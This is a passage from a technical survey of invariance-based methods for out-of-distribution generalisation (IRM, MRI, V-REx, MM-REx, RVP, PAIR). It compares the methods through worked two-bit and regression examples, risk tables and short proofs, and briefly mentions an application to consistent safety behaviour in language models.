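If w2 = 0, then w1 is either 0 or a, which gives the zero predictor and the invariant one. Otherwise w1 = 1/(2a), and substituting this into either equation gives w2 = ±√(½ − 1/(4a²)). Kamath and colleagues, who owe this derivation to Léon Bottou, point out that these last two solutions exist only when a² exceeds ½, which requires α to be below 0.146 or above 0.854. With α = 0.25, the ellipses meet only at the zero and invariant predictors, and IRMv1 with a large enough weight has the invariant predictor as its optimum.

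With α = 0.1 they meet at four points. Kamath and colleagues train on β = 0.2 and β = 0.25 and test on β = 0.9. The risk formula gives the following losses.

| Predictor | w1 | w2 | β = 0.2 (training) | β = 0.25 (training) | β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Invariant | 0.8 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Third intersection | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.382 |
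| Fourth intersection | 0.625 | −0.331 | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.118 |
| ERM (penalty not zero) | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.304 |

Kamath and colleagues report a test loss of 0.28 for ERM, but calculating it directly from their printed predictor gives 0.304. The ranking is the same with either value. As in Huh and Baidya's regression, the predictor that solves the relaxed problem uses the spurious feature, here the third. Its test loss is more than twice that of the invariant predictor and higher than that of ERM.

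Raising the penalty weight λ makes the problem worse. Kamath and colleagues found that as λ grows, the IRMv1 optimum moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to the third intersection, and the weight on the spurious bit rises from 0.246 to 0.331. Adding environments does not help either, because the values of w1 and w2 at the intersections do not depend on β, so the ellipse of every further environment passes through the same four points. The optimum is the invariant predictor only if the average β in training lies between about 0.29 and 0.71, where the spurious bit is weakly correlated with the label.

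The harm is in the loss, not the accuracy, because all the predictors in the table except zero have the same sign as X1 and so label 90% of examples correctly in every environment. In the test environment the two bits disagree on 82% of inputs, and the first bit is right on about 99% of those. The third predictor outputs only ±0.294 on these inputs, which is far too close to zero given how often the first bit is right.

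The effect also occurred in neural networks, but it was weaker. On Colored MNIST with α = 0.1 and the original architecture, Kamath and colleagues found about the same test loss for IRMv1 and ERM, whereas IRMv1 had been clearly better with α = 0.25. The failure was clearer in a network that processed digit and colour in separate branches. The same problem occurs with cross-entropy in the two-bit example when α is below about 0.077.

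The zero predictor causes a different problem. Arjovsky and colleagues knew that it has zero penalty and expected the average loss to rule it out, which it does at the global optimum. But moving from 0 to 0.5·X1 in the original example means passing through 0.25·X1, where the penalty, with a weight of 1,000, adds 7.8 to the objective. The full move lowers the average loss by only 0.125. Gradient descent can therefore stay stuck near zero, as Huh and Baidya observed in networks they trained with a penalty.

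When the weights are very close to zero, however, the penalty has little effect. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) expands the penalty for a model whose coefficient is the product of two trained weights. The expansion starts at fourth order in those weights, while the loss has second-order terms. Unless λ is very large, the average loss therefore mainly determines the first steps from small weights, and the penalty has little influence on which features begin to grow.

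### Comparing environments directly

Huh and Baidya trace the failure to the way IRM obtains its invariance. For squared loss, the exact constraint requires E[Y | f] = f in each environment. Because f is the same function in every environment, the conditional expectations also agree across environments, as a by-product of each one equalling f.

The relaxed constraint requires E[fY] = E[f²] in each environment. Its right-hand side is an average over the inputs, so it changes when their distribution changes. For the third predictor above, both sides equal 0.698 at β = 0.2, 0.665 at β = 0.25 and 0.235 at β = 0.9. The predictor therefore satisfies the constraint in all three environments, even though the value of the two sides differs between environments.

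Their alternative is to compare the environments with each other. They call it MRI, for Mirror Reflected IRM, because it swaps the roles of prediction and label. The full condition is that E[f | Y], the mean prediction for each label, should be the same in every environment. The practical version requires only that

E[fY] is the same in every environment.

In the two-bit example, E[fY] = a·w1 + b·w2. This is the same in two environments with different values of b only if w2 = 0. The feasible set is therefore a straight line rather than a few isolated points, and it contains every predictor that ignores the second bit. Minimising the average loss along that line gives the invariant predictor, a·X1, for both α = 0.1 and α = 0.25. Because the loss and the constraint are both convex here, there are no other local optima.

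Requiring E[f² − fY] to be equal across environments, without requiring it to be zero, would not have been enough. Huh and Baidya also tried this weaker constraint, which is satisfied on two lines, w2 = 0 and w1 = 1/(2a). When α = 0.1, the best point on the second line has an average training loss of 0.158, below the invariant predictor's 0.18, so the solver would again return a predictor that uses the spurious bit.

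For linear predictors, Huh and Baidya prove that MRI removes every spurious feature if there are more training environments than spurious dimensions and the environments differ in enough directions. The theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires the same number of environments but also assumes Gaussian noise and binary labels. Huh and Baidya also compared MRI with IRMv1 on a version of Colored MNIST where the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time. They trained both with the augmented Lagrangian, which greatly improved IRMv1. The test loss was 0.29 for MRI and 0.47 for IRMv1, against 0.24 for a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. This difference would not have been visible from test accuracy alone, which was 90% for MRI and 91% for IRMv1.

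MRI needs a stronger assumption than the exact IRM constraint does, namely that the labels and the invariant features each keep the same distribution across environments. The regression with a cause and an effect breaks this assumption, and MRI fails completely there. In that example E[fY] = σ²·(w1 + 2·w2), which can be equal at σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if it is zero. No predictor with E[fY] = 0 has a lower squared error than the zero predictor, so MRI returns the zero predictor. L_IRM does well in the same example because, among linear predictors, it is zero only for X1 and the zero predictor, and the average loss picks X1. Choosing between the two conditions therefore requires judging whether the labels and invariant features keep their distributions across environments.

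*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* penalises the largest squared difference between environments in the covariance of label and feature, which is close to the MRI condition. The paper likewise keeps the joint distribution of label and genuine features fixed. In its construction, the penalty is proportional to the square of the gap between the environments, so halving the gap quarters the penalty for the same use of the spurious feature.

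### Invariance on the training environments only

Even the exact IRM constraint can be satisfied trivially when environments share no feature values. If every X-ray carries a mark identifying its hospital and the representation keeps the mark, a classifier can apply a different rule to each hospital and be optimal in all of them. Its optimality in those hospitals is no evidence of how it will perform in a new one.

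Rosenfeld and colleagues use a related idea to prove a theorem about non-linear predictors. They draw a ball around the mean of each training environment in the space of spurious features, wide enough to hold nearly all of that environment's examples. Their representation outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them, where the predictor matches ERM's. With 100 spurious dimensions and a suitable radius, at most about four training examples in a million fall outside the balls. The gradient penalty is roughly proportional to the square of that fraction, so it is nearly zero.

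In a new environment whose mean is far from all the training means, nearly every example falls outside the balls, so the predictor behaves as an ERM predictor would. If the training environments are similar and the relation between the spurious features and the label reverses strongly enough, it misclassifies more than 97% of the new examples.

The proof shows only that such a predictor exists, and gradient descent might not find it. Still, it means that a small L_IRM is not enough to infer good behaviour far from the training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM has no basic advantage over ERM in this setting, because IRM is reliable only in environments similar to the training ones, where ERM would also do well. Huh and Baidya acknowledge that MRI also needs environments that overlap substantially. On two image collections without such overlap, neither method improved much on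 ERM.

Even infinitely many training environments that overlap fully may not rule out a later change in the first bit. Kamath and colleagues construct a continuous path of two-bit environments along which α stays at 0.1 while β rises to 0.3, after which α starts to change. But almost any two environments are enough for the exact constraint if inputs and labels are finite in number and the probabilities follow an analytic function, one whose values on any short stretch determine it everywhere. For the relaxed constraint, Kamath and colleagues could prove sufficiency only for a continuum of training environments.

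Finally, even when the training data identify every invariant predictor correctly, minimising the average loss can select the wrong one, because a predictor's risk can vary between environments even if the mean label given its feature does not. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two features that take the values −1, 0 and 1. The mean label given either feature alone is 0.3 times that feature in every environment, so 0.3·X1 and 0.3·X2 are both invariant. The first always has a risk of 0.47. The second has a risk of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ ranges from −1/6 to 1/3 across environments. Its risk rises with θ because X2 is zero more often when θ is large. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects 0.3·X2, whose risk in a new environment can approach 0.5, the risk of the zero predictor.

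### IRM as total variation

Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, relate the gradient penalty to total variation, a tool from image restoration. The total variation of a function is the size of its gradient added up over its domain, and keeping it small removes noise from a picture. Lai and Wang treat the classifier as something that varies with the environment. Under certain conditions, the IRMv1 penalty is then the average squared gradient of the risk with respect to the classifier, which is a squared form of total variation. One condition is that the environment affects the risk only through the classifier and is uncorrelated with the representation, which presupposes much of what IRM is meant to achieve.

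This reading suggests another penalty. In image restoration, averaging the absolute size of the gradient preserves sharp edges better than averaging its square. Lai and Wang therefore square the average absolute gradient instead of averaging the squared gradients. In their simulations with known environments, this raised accuracy in the worst test environment by 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points over IRM, which is less than the standard deviation of IRM's accuracy across repeated runs.

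They also conclude that a penalty of this kind could reproduce the OOD risk only if the weight λ varied with the representation and the training environments were rich enough to include every environment that might occur. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) addresses the first requirement by making λ the output of a second set of parameters, trained to increase the penalty while the main model learns to reduce the total loss. This version outperformed the one with a fixed weight in most of the paper's experiments.

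Neither change affects which predictors have zero penalty when the classifier is a single multiplier. An average of absolute gradients is zero exactly when an average of squared gradients is, and a zero penalty stays zero under any weight. The third intersection in the α = 0.1 case therefore remains feasible. However, its two training risks differ (0.151 and 0.167), so a tight enough bound on their variance would exclude it.

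## The V-REx constraint of equal risks across environments

The V-REx constraint, L_VREx ≤ ε2, limits how much the risk may vary across training environments. With ε2 = 0, the risk must be the same in all of them. In the two-bit example, this is enough to select the invariant predictor. Any predictor's risk there is a linear function of β, so if it is the same at two values of β, it is the same at all of them, including β = 0.5, where no predictor does better than the invariant one. The invariant predictor therefore has the lowest loss among all predictors with equal risks, both for α = 0.1, where IRMv1 fails, and for α = 0.25.

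### From mixtures to extrapolated environments

Krueger and colleagues arrive at the constraint by extending group DRO, whose mixtures weight the training risks by non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) keeps the sum at 1 but lets each weight fall as low as −k. To find the worst case for a given predictor, put the weight −k on every environment except the one with the highest risk, which gets the rest. With m environments, the quantity to minimise is then

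(1 + m·k) × (the highest training risk) − k × (the sum of all m training risks).

Setting k = 0 gives group DRO. As k grows, the objective penalises differences between the risks more heavily, and in the limit the risks must be equal.

Negative weights can describe environments outside the range of the training data. In the two-bit example, a weight of 8 on the environment with β = 0.2 and −7 on the one with β = 0.1 gives β = 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9, which is exactly the test environment. Smaller values of k reach less far:

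| k | Values of β covered | Risk at β = 0.1 | Risk at β = 0.2 | Risk at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (group DRO) | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.182 | 0.264 | 0.834 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.230 | 0.279 | 0.621 |
| 2 | −0.1 to 0.4 | 0.295 | 0.318 | 0.478 |
| 3 | −0.2 to 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

At k = 3 the range reaches β = 0.5 and MM-REx returns the invariant predictor. Larger values of k do not change the result.

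The last two rows also cover negative values of β, which no real environment can have. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their extrapolated "distributions" can assign negative probabilities to some examples. The negative values don't affect the worst case for these predictors, which is at the upper end of the range.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, object that MM-REx extrapolates less than it seems to. The worst case is always one of m fixed combinations, so the method only minimises a weighted sum of the worst and the average training loss. They also analyse a repeated game in which an opponent picks a new environment each round and the learner retrains after seeing it. If the opponent may use only mixtures, ERM on all the environments seen so far achieves the best possible rate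 of improvement. If the opponent may use negative weights and reacts to the learner's choice, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed predictor. If the opponent instead fixes the whole sequence in advance, providing this guarantee is NP-hard. Because these results concern the worst sequence of environments for a learner who retrains on each one, they leave open whether V-REx beats ERM on one particular unseen environment.

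### The variance penalty and the risk plane

Krueger and colleagues found that penalising the variance of the risks was simpler and more stable than MM-REx, and that it worked better. V-REx minimises

average training loss + c × (variance of the training risks).

With two environments, MM-REx penalises the absolute difference between the risks and V-REx penalises the squared difference. The gradient of the absolute difference jumps where the two risks are equal, whereas the gradient of the squared difference shrinks smoothly to zero as the risks converge.

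Differentiating the V-REx objective shows how it treats each environment. The gradient of the risk in environment e enters with the weight

(1/m) × (1 + 2c × (R_e − the average risk)).

An environment with above-average risk gets extra weight. If an environment's risk is more than 1/(2c) below the average, its weight is negative, and its part of the training step pushes its loss up.

In the two-bit example, the bound ε2 = 0.001 corresponded to a penalty weight of about 32. The solution then weights the two environments by about −0.5 and 1.5, so the predictor is the best one for β ≈ 0.25, slightly outside the training range. Reaching β = 0.5 would take environment weights of −3 and 4. The formula gives these only as c goes to infinity, because the two risks are equal at β = 0.5. MM-REx reaches β = 0.5 at k = 3.

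Krueger and colleagues picture each data distribution as a point on a floor and a predictor's risk as the height above it. The heights over the training distributions and all their weighted combinations lie on a flat surface, which they call the risk plane. ERM lowers the average height over the training points but may leave the plane steep, so that the risk climbs quickly beyond them. V-REx levels the plane by equalising the training risks.

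In the two-bit example the plane is a line, and under ERM its slope is 1.023 per unit of β. Flattening the line raises the risk in the easiest environment from 0.167 to 0.375. Krueger and colleagues saw the same effect on Colored MNIST. The network still used colour at the penalty weight that gave the lowest worst-case training risk, which is group DRO's criterion. It relied on shape only at a larger weight, where the training risks were higher.

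Equal risk across groups is also a proposed definition of fairness. Under that definition, equal risk is the goal, whereas V-REx uses it as evidence about which features to trust.

### What a bound on the variance guarantees

Suppose that the highest of m training risks exceeds their average by d. The other m − 1 deviations from the average then add up to −d, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at d²/(m − 1). The variance V is the mean of all m squared deviations, so

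m·V ≥ d² + d²/(m − 1), and therefore d ≤ √((m − 1)·V).

A constraint V ≤ ε thus guarantees that

worst training risk ≤ average training risk + √((m − 1)·ε).

If four hospitals have an average risk of 0.30 and the variance of their risks is at most 0.0012, the worst risk can be at most 0.30 + √(3 × 0.0012) = 0.36. Risks of 0.36, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.28 reach that limit. If two hospitals share a higher risk and two share a lower one, the same variance bound allows a worst risk of only about 0.335. With only two environments, the worse risk is always exactly √V above the average, where V is the variance of the risks.

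Some software divides by m − 1 instead of m when it computes a variance, which doubles the result for two environments, so the tolerance has to match the divisor used. Lai and Wang write V-REx for any probability distribution over environments, so the weights may be unequal. For an environment with weight p in both the average and the variance, the last term of the guarantee becomes √(ε·(1 − p)/p). The risk in an environment with a tenth of the weight can therefore be up to 3√ε above the average.

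Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, prove a more general inequality that also allows negative weights. For any weights q_e that add up to 1,

the weighted sum of the training risks ≤ average risk + √(D·V),

where D is the mean of (m·q_e − 1)² over the environments. Putting all the weight on one environment gives D = m − 1 and the guarantee above. The test environment in the two-bit example has weights of −7 and 8, so D = 225 and its risk is at most 15√V above the average. With V = 0.0001 and the average loss of 0.314 found earlier, the limit is 0.464, exactly the test risk of that predictor. Measurement errors grow in the same way: if each training risk is off by 0.01, the extrapolated risk can be off by 0.15.

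The guarantee covers only environments that are weighted combinations of the training ones. Every combination of the two training environments has α = 0.25, so we cannot infer the invariant predictor's risk at α = 0.9 from the zero variance of its risk across the training environments. A small variance helps predict the risk in a new environment only if that environment differs from the training ones in the way they differ from each other.

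Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, instead assume that the training and test environments are random draws from one population. They fit a distribution to the training risks and minimise a high quantile of it. If the fitted distribution is normal, the 95% quantile is the average risk plus 1.645√V. Given enough training environments, this estimates the level that the risk will stay below in 95% of new environments. With two or three, the quantile depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

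### Penalising the standard deviation

These bounds all contain the square root of the variance, and Xie and colleagues accordingly propose to penalise the standard deviation in place of the variance. Their method, Risk Variance Penalization (RVP), minimises

average training loss + λ·√V.

With two environments, RVP with λ = 1 + 2k is the same as MM-REx, so in the two-bit example RVP returns the invariant predictor at the finite weight λ = 7. With more environments, Xie and colleagues show that for any predictor some λ makes the two objectives equal. That λ can differ between predictors, so the two methods may choose different predictors.

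RVP also comes with a rule for choosing λ. If the m training environments are random draws from a population, then setting λ = 1.96/√m makes the average risk over the population fall below the RVP objective with probability about 97.5%. This result requires many environments and a predictor chosen in advance, and it applies to the average risk, not the worst. In the two-bit example, the rule gives λ = 1.39, far below 7, and the resulting predictor has a test risk of 0.785.

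The standard deviation is zero exactly when the variance is, so RVP does not change which predictors satisfy the exact constraint. Some of these predictors use the spurious feature, as 2·X1 + X2 does in the two-bit example, and only the average loss rules them out. Xie and colleagues demonstrated this on Colored MNIST by training networks to have equal risks at a prescribed level instead of the lowest possible one. The best accuracy was almost the same when they replaced the informative digits with uninformative ones, so the networks had ignored the digit. Depending on the prescribed level, the networks predicted either the label indicated by the colour or its opposite.

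### When equal risks identify the causes

Krueger and colleagues prove two theorems giving conditions under which the predictor with the lowest risk, among those with exactly equal risks across environments, is based on the causes of the label. Both theorems require that the inputs include all the direct causes of the label and that environments differ only through interventions on the inputs, meaning changes to how the inputs arise. The way the label depends on its causes must stay fixed. The noise must also be equal across inputs, so that the lowest achievable loss is the same for every input.

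The first theorem concerns linear models with normally distributed noise and squared error. If the environments include, for each input, three distinct interventions that set it to a constant, the predictor has the true causal coefficients. Ten inputs would therefore need thirty such environments.

A small version of the proof uses the earlier regression, in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. Suppose an intervention sets X2 to the constant x. The squared-error risk of w1·X1 + w2·X2 is then w2²x² plus a term that does not depend on x. The risk is the same for x = 1 and x = −1, so two interventions may not be enough to rule out a nonzero w2. A third, with x = 2, has the same risk only if w2 = 0. Setting X1 to three different constants then forces w1 = 1 in the same way. In general, the risk is a quadratic function of the constant, and a non-constant quadratic takes any given value at most twice.

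The second theorem does not assume linearity, but it requires the loss to be a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the label's true distribution minimises the expected loss. If the risks are equal across all possible interventions on the inputs, the predictor gives the label's true distribution given its causes. This is because, for any input value, one of these interventions fixes the input at that value, and every other prediction has a higher expected loss in that environment.

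Krueger and colleagues offer this result only for insight, since it requires infinitely many environments. These environments already include every one the predictor could meet, so minimising the worst risk over them would give the same predictor. The linear theorem is more useful because it requires only finitely many environments.

Eastwood and colleagues later weakened the assumptions of the linear theorem. They require only that the label be a linear function of the inputs plus noise, not particular interventions or a linear model of the inputs. The environments must differ enough that no wrong set of coefficients can match the causal predictor's risk in all of them, or beat it by the same amount in all of them. They still require the causal predictor's risk to be the same in every environment, and point out that any method that infers causes from equal risks needs this assumption.

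### Covariate shift and changing observations

V-REx can also help under covariate shift if the model is too limited to handle every input well. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that cannot distinguish two kinds of input, "cheap" and "costly", and answers "cheap" with a fixed probability p. Suppose that calling a cheap input costly has a loss of 1 and the opposite mistake has a loss of 3. If costly inputs make up 10% of one training environment and 20% of another, both ERM and group DRO always answer "cheap". Their loss averages 0.45 in training but rises to 2.7 when 90% of the inputs are costly. Equal risks require p = 0.25, which gives a loss of 0.75 whatever the proportion of costly inputs.

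Krueger and colleagues tested this on networks with three variants of Colored MNIST. The training environments in these variants also differed in the balance between the two classes, in how often particular digits appeared, or in which of two versions of red and green they contained. V-REx and IRM perform about equally on the standard task, but with the settings Arjovsky and colleagues had used for IRM, V-REx was clearly more accurate than IRM in all three variants.

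They then tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance, in case the original settings were a poor choice for IRM. At some strong imbalances IRM never beat chance, while V-REx did so in 4.4% of trials with unbalanced classes, 23.7% with unbalanced digits and 2.0% with unbalanced colours. Most settings still failed for both methods. When the imbalance was mild, IRM had more successful settings, and V-REx was more likely to learn a degenerate rule such as "not the colour", which was more accurate in the test environment than in training.

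Krueger and colleagues also tested V-REx in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to control a simulated body. The agent received a noisy version of the body's state, along with noise-free copies of one or two state components multiplied by a factor. The factor was 1 or 2 in the training environments and 3 in the test environment. The copies helped predict rewards because they had no noise, but their relation to the reward changed with the factor. After tuning the methods on a cart-pole task, they ran each one ten times on a walking task and a finger-spinning task. V-REx outperformed both IRM and ERM.

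The mix of inputs and the amount of noise both vary in these tasks. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the benefit of handling the change in inputs outweighed the difficulty caused by the change in noise. They did not vary the two separately, so this remains an interpretation. The test also favoured extrapolation, since going from 2 to 3 continues the change from 1 to 2.

### Unequal noise

V-REx does badly when the label is noisier in some environments than in others. Krueger and colleagues tested it on the simulated linear models from Arjovsky and colleagues and measured the squared error of the estimated coefficients. V-REx was about as accurate as IRM when the noise in the effects of the label varied between environments. When the noise in the label varied instead, V-REx's error on the coefficients of the effects was 19.2 in one set-up, compared with 0.10 for IRM.

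The regression with a cause and an effect shows what happens. For w1·X1 + w2·X2, the mean squared error is

(w1 + w2 − 1)²·σ² + (1 − w2)²·σ² + w2².

The errors at σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 are equal only if both squares that multiply σ² are zero, which requires w2 = 1 and w1 = 0. The V-REx predictor therefore outputs the effect X2 and gives the cause X1 no weight, with an error of 1 in both environments. The constraint excludes the causal predictor X1 because its errors are 10 and 20. If somebody sets X2 to 1,000,000, the V-REx predictor outputs 1,000,000, even though setting X2 does not change the target.

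The risk in an environment may be high because the model fits that environment poorly, in which case giving it more weight helps, or because the labels there contain more irreducible noise. The cause cannot be identified from the risk alone. When the cause is noise, a model can meet the constraint only by doing worse in the less noisy environments or by using a feature that happens to equalise the risks. IRM avoids this problem because its exact constraint compares the mean label given the features, and noise with mean zero does not change that mean.

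A similar effect can appear at the start of training. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* expands the V-REx penalty for a model with weights close to zero. The leading term depends on whether a feature is more strongly related to the label in the environments where the zero predictor has a higher risk. Using such a feature narrows the gap between the risks and so reduces the penalty, whether or not the feature is spurious. When the zero predictor has the same risk in every environment, as in the two-bit example, this term vanishes.

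### Baselines for the noise

One fix is to subtract a baseline from each environment's risk and equalise what remains. Krueger and colleagues tried the variance of the label as the baseline. In the set-up above, this reduced the error on the coefficients of the effects from 19.2 to 1.0, which is still ten times IRM's error. However, it raised the error on the coefficients of the causes from 0.04 to 0.77. It also made V-REx much worse in simulations where the label noise did not vary.

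Subtracting the variance of the label from the causal predictor's errors does not make them equal, because that variance includes the part that the causes explain. In the regression, the errors in the two environments are 10 and 20 and the label variances are 20 and 40, so the subtraction leaves −10 and −20. Subtracting the noise variance, 10 and 20, would work, but it is the error of the causal predictor, and the method is supposed to find that predictor.

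Another candidate is the lowest risk that any available model can achieve in the environment. A model's regret is the amount by which its risk exceeds this minimum. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimising the worst regret instead of the worst risk. In their example, one distribution has no noise and the other has a noise level of 0.25. The model with the lowest worst risk has a regret of up to 0.21, while the model with the lowest worst regret has a regret of at most 0.03.

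The drawback is having to estimate the lowest risk for every environment. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that the bias from these estimates can be controlled. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) avoids computing them and nearly halves the running time. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, its method had lower regret than group DRO when the groups differed in noise, but slightly higher regret when they did not.

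Replacing risk with regret corrects the worst-case objective, but it does not work for V-REx. Regret is measured against the best model for each environment, which will use the spurious feature if that helps there. In the two-bit example, the lowest achievable risks are 0.161 at β = 0.1 and 0.264 at β = 0.2. The invariant predictor has a risk of 0.375 in both environments, so its regrets are 0.214 and 0.111, and a constraint of equal regrets would exclude it.

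If one environment is known to be more reliable than the others, it can serve as a fixed reference. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a language model that should respond consistently when the same request comes in different forms. A program could check the answers to some forms, such as multiple choice, while another model judged the open-ended responses, which is less reliable. With the V-REx penalty, the share of safety requests that the model handled correctly in every form fell from 71% to 35%. In mathematics, where a program could check most answers, the share fell only from 65% to 61%.

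Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the negative weight on the easier environment, which lets the penalty close the gap by making the model worse on the checkable forms. The shares are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, because they combine all the forms of a request. Their alternative penalises the squared gap between the risk on each open-ended form and the risk on the checkable forms, and treats the checkable risk as a constant when computing the gradient. The penalty then no longer directly pushes the model to do worse on the checkable forms, and the share for safety rose to 85%. The method still assumes that every form should have the same risk. The equivalent assumption would not hold for two hospitals whose labels contain different amounts of noise.

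## Using both constraints together

A bound on the variance of the risks can exclude the predictor that IRMv1 wrongly prefers when α = 0.1. Chen and colleagues build on this in Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization (PAIR), which treats the average loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the variance of the risks as three objectives. A solver adjusts their weights at every training step.

### How the invariant predictor drops off the Pareto front

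Chen and colleagues diagnose IRMv1's failure with two-bit environments that have α = 0.1 and β = 0.11 and 0.4. The ellipses meet at the same four points as in the earlier α = 0.1 example. The risk formula gives these values for three of them and for ERM:

| Predictor | Risk at β = 0.11 | Risk at β = 0.4 | Average | L_IRM | L_VREx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0 | 0 |
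| Third intersection | 0.121 | 0.217 | 0.169 | 0 | 0.0023 |
| Zero | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| ERM | 0.136 | 0.187 | 0.162 | 0.00016 | 0.00066 |

The third intersection has the same penalty as the invariant predictor and a lower average loss, so its weighted sum is 0.011 lower whatever weight the penalty gets. Bounding L_IRM does not help either, because both predictors meet every bound.

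The third intersection dominates the invariant predictor because the two training risks are averaged. When the two risks count as separate objectives alongside the penalty, the invariant predictor is not dominated, although Chen and colleagues state that it is. The third intersection has a higher risk than the invariant predictor at β = 0.4, and no other predictor with zero penalty beats the invariant one in both environments.

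Adding the variance as an objective puts the invariant predictor back on the Pareto front, because the third intersection has a higher variance. Any bound ε2 below 0.0023 excludes the third intersection. The bound has to be much tighter when the environments are more alike. With β = 0.2 and 0.25, the variance for the third intersection is only 0.00007.

Proposition 1 of the paper generalises the example. For any α between 0 and 1, the two-bit predictors with both L_IRM = 0 and L_VREx = 0 are exactly those that satisfy the original IRM constraint. The formal version covers squared and logistic loss, but only for odd predictors. A corollary shows that any two training environments with different values of β are enough.

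### A proof for two bits

For squared loss, the proof takes a few lines. Let f = w1·X1 + w2·X2, let a = 1 − 2α lie strictly between 0 and 1, and let b and b′ be the two environments' values of 1 − 2β. Subtracting one risk from the other leaves

R − R′ = (b − b′)·w2·(a·w1 − 1).

The risks are therefore equal only if w2 = 0 or w1 = 1/a.

As in the earlier calculation with the ellipses, the IRM condition requires

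w2·(2a·w1 − 1) = 0.

When w2 = 0, the condition allows only w1 = 0 or w1 = a. If w1 = 1/a, the bracket equals 1, so w2 must be 0. But 1/a is neither 0 nor a when a is below 1, so no predictor with w1 = 1/a meets both constraints.

Only the zero predictor and a·X1 satisfy both constraints. The average loss is ½ for the zero predictor and ½(1 − a²) for a·X1, so minimising it selects a·X1, the invariant predictor.

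The solutions with w1 = 1/a exist because squared loss increases when a prediction overshoots the label. The labels are ±1, and a predictor with w1 above 1, such as 2·X1 + X2, overshoots them on some inputs. That predictor had equal risks in the α = 0.25 example. Logistic loss never increases as a correct prediction becomes more confident, and Chen and colleagues prove that under this loss an odd predictor with equal risks cannot depend on the second bit. The IRM condition then only fixes the scale, so the predictor is either 0 or log((1 − α)/α) times X1.

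Without the restriction to odd predictors, Chen and colleagues note, a whole circle of predictors meets both constraints under squared loss. With α = 0.1, one of them is

f = 0.4·X1 + 0.4·X1·X2,

which outputs 0.8·X1 when the second bit is +1 and zero when it is −1. It plainly uses the spurious bit, yet L_IRM is zero and the risk is 0.34 in every environment. The proposition's claim about which predictors are feasible thus depends on oddness. The final choice does not, because the invariant predictor has the lowest average loss on the circle.

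### What the IRM term adds

As shown earlier, minimising the average loss subject to equal risks selects the invariant predictor here, even without the IRM constraint. The proposition therefore shows that IRMv1 needs the variance term, but it does not show that the IRM term is necessary for V-REx.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx alone resolves the two-bit failure, but their case for keeping the IRM term is mainly empirical. They trained networks on Colored MNIST with α = 0.25, holding one training environment at β = 0.1 and moving the other towards it. V-REx's test accuracy fell more sharply than IRMv1's as the environments became more alike. They attribute this to the gradient of the variance vanishing when the spurious feature barely varies, while the IRM penalty still gives a signal. Small batches make this worse because their variance estimates are noisy.

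The two-bit formulas support only part of that explanation. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* derives how strongly each penalty acts on a feature while the weights are still close to zero. The strength depends on the average product of the feature and the label in each environment. For IRMv1, it depends on the mean square of this average across environments, and for V-REx, it depends on the variance when the zero predictor has the same risk in every environment.

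For the second bit in the original example, the products are 0.8 and 0.6, with a variance of 0.01 and a mean square of 0.5. If both environments had β = 0.1, the variance would be zero but the mean square would be 0.64, so the IRM signal would persist. That signal is not specific to the spurious bit, because IRMv1 also penalises the first bit, which has a product of 0.5 in both environments and a mean square of 0.25. At the ERM predictor, roughly where PAIR's second phase begins, both penalties shrink with about the square of the gap between the environments. The IRM term may still have helped the networks, but the persistence of its gradient is weak evidence that it moved them away from colour.

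The two constraints can also conflict. Chen and colleagues prove that, under squared loss, an invariant predictor has equal risks if the mean squared label and the distribution of the invariant features are the same in every environment. Neither condition holds in the regression with a cause and an effect. The only predictors that satisfy L_IRM = 0 there are the one that uses the cause X1 alone and the zero predictor, but equal risks require a predictor that uses the effect X2 alone, so no linear predictor meets both constraints exactly.

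Chen and colleagues suggest positive tolerances for cases where noise makes the exact constraints impossible to satisfy. In this regression, the errors of X1 are 10 and 20, so the variance bound must be at least 25 to admit X1. With a bound that loose, only the IRM constraint excludes X2. The IRM term is therefore most useful when label noise differs between environments, but only if the user has loosened the variance bound enough to admit predictors like X1.

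### How PAIR balances the three terms

PAIR trains in two phases. In the first, which Chen and colleagues call the descent phase, the network minimises only the average loss. In the second, the balance phase, a preference vector sets the target ratios between the average loss, L_IRM and L_VREx. The solver works towards making the product of each loss and its preference the same for all three. For most experiments the vector is (1, 10¹⁰, 10¹²), in that order.

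Taken literally, those numbers require an L_IRM of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ and a variance of 5 × 10⁻¹³ when the average loss is 0.5. With two environments, that variance means the risks differ by only about 0.0000014. Training is unlikely to reach these values, so in practice the vector serves to keep pushing both OOD terms down without ignoring the average loss. A tolerance, by contrast, fixes the value of a term but not its ratio to the other terms.

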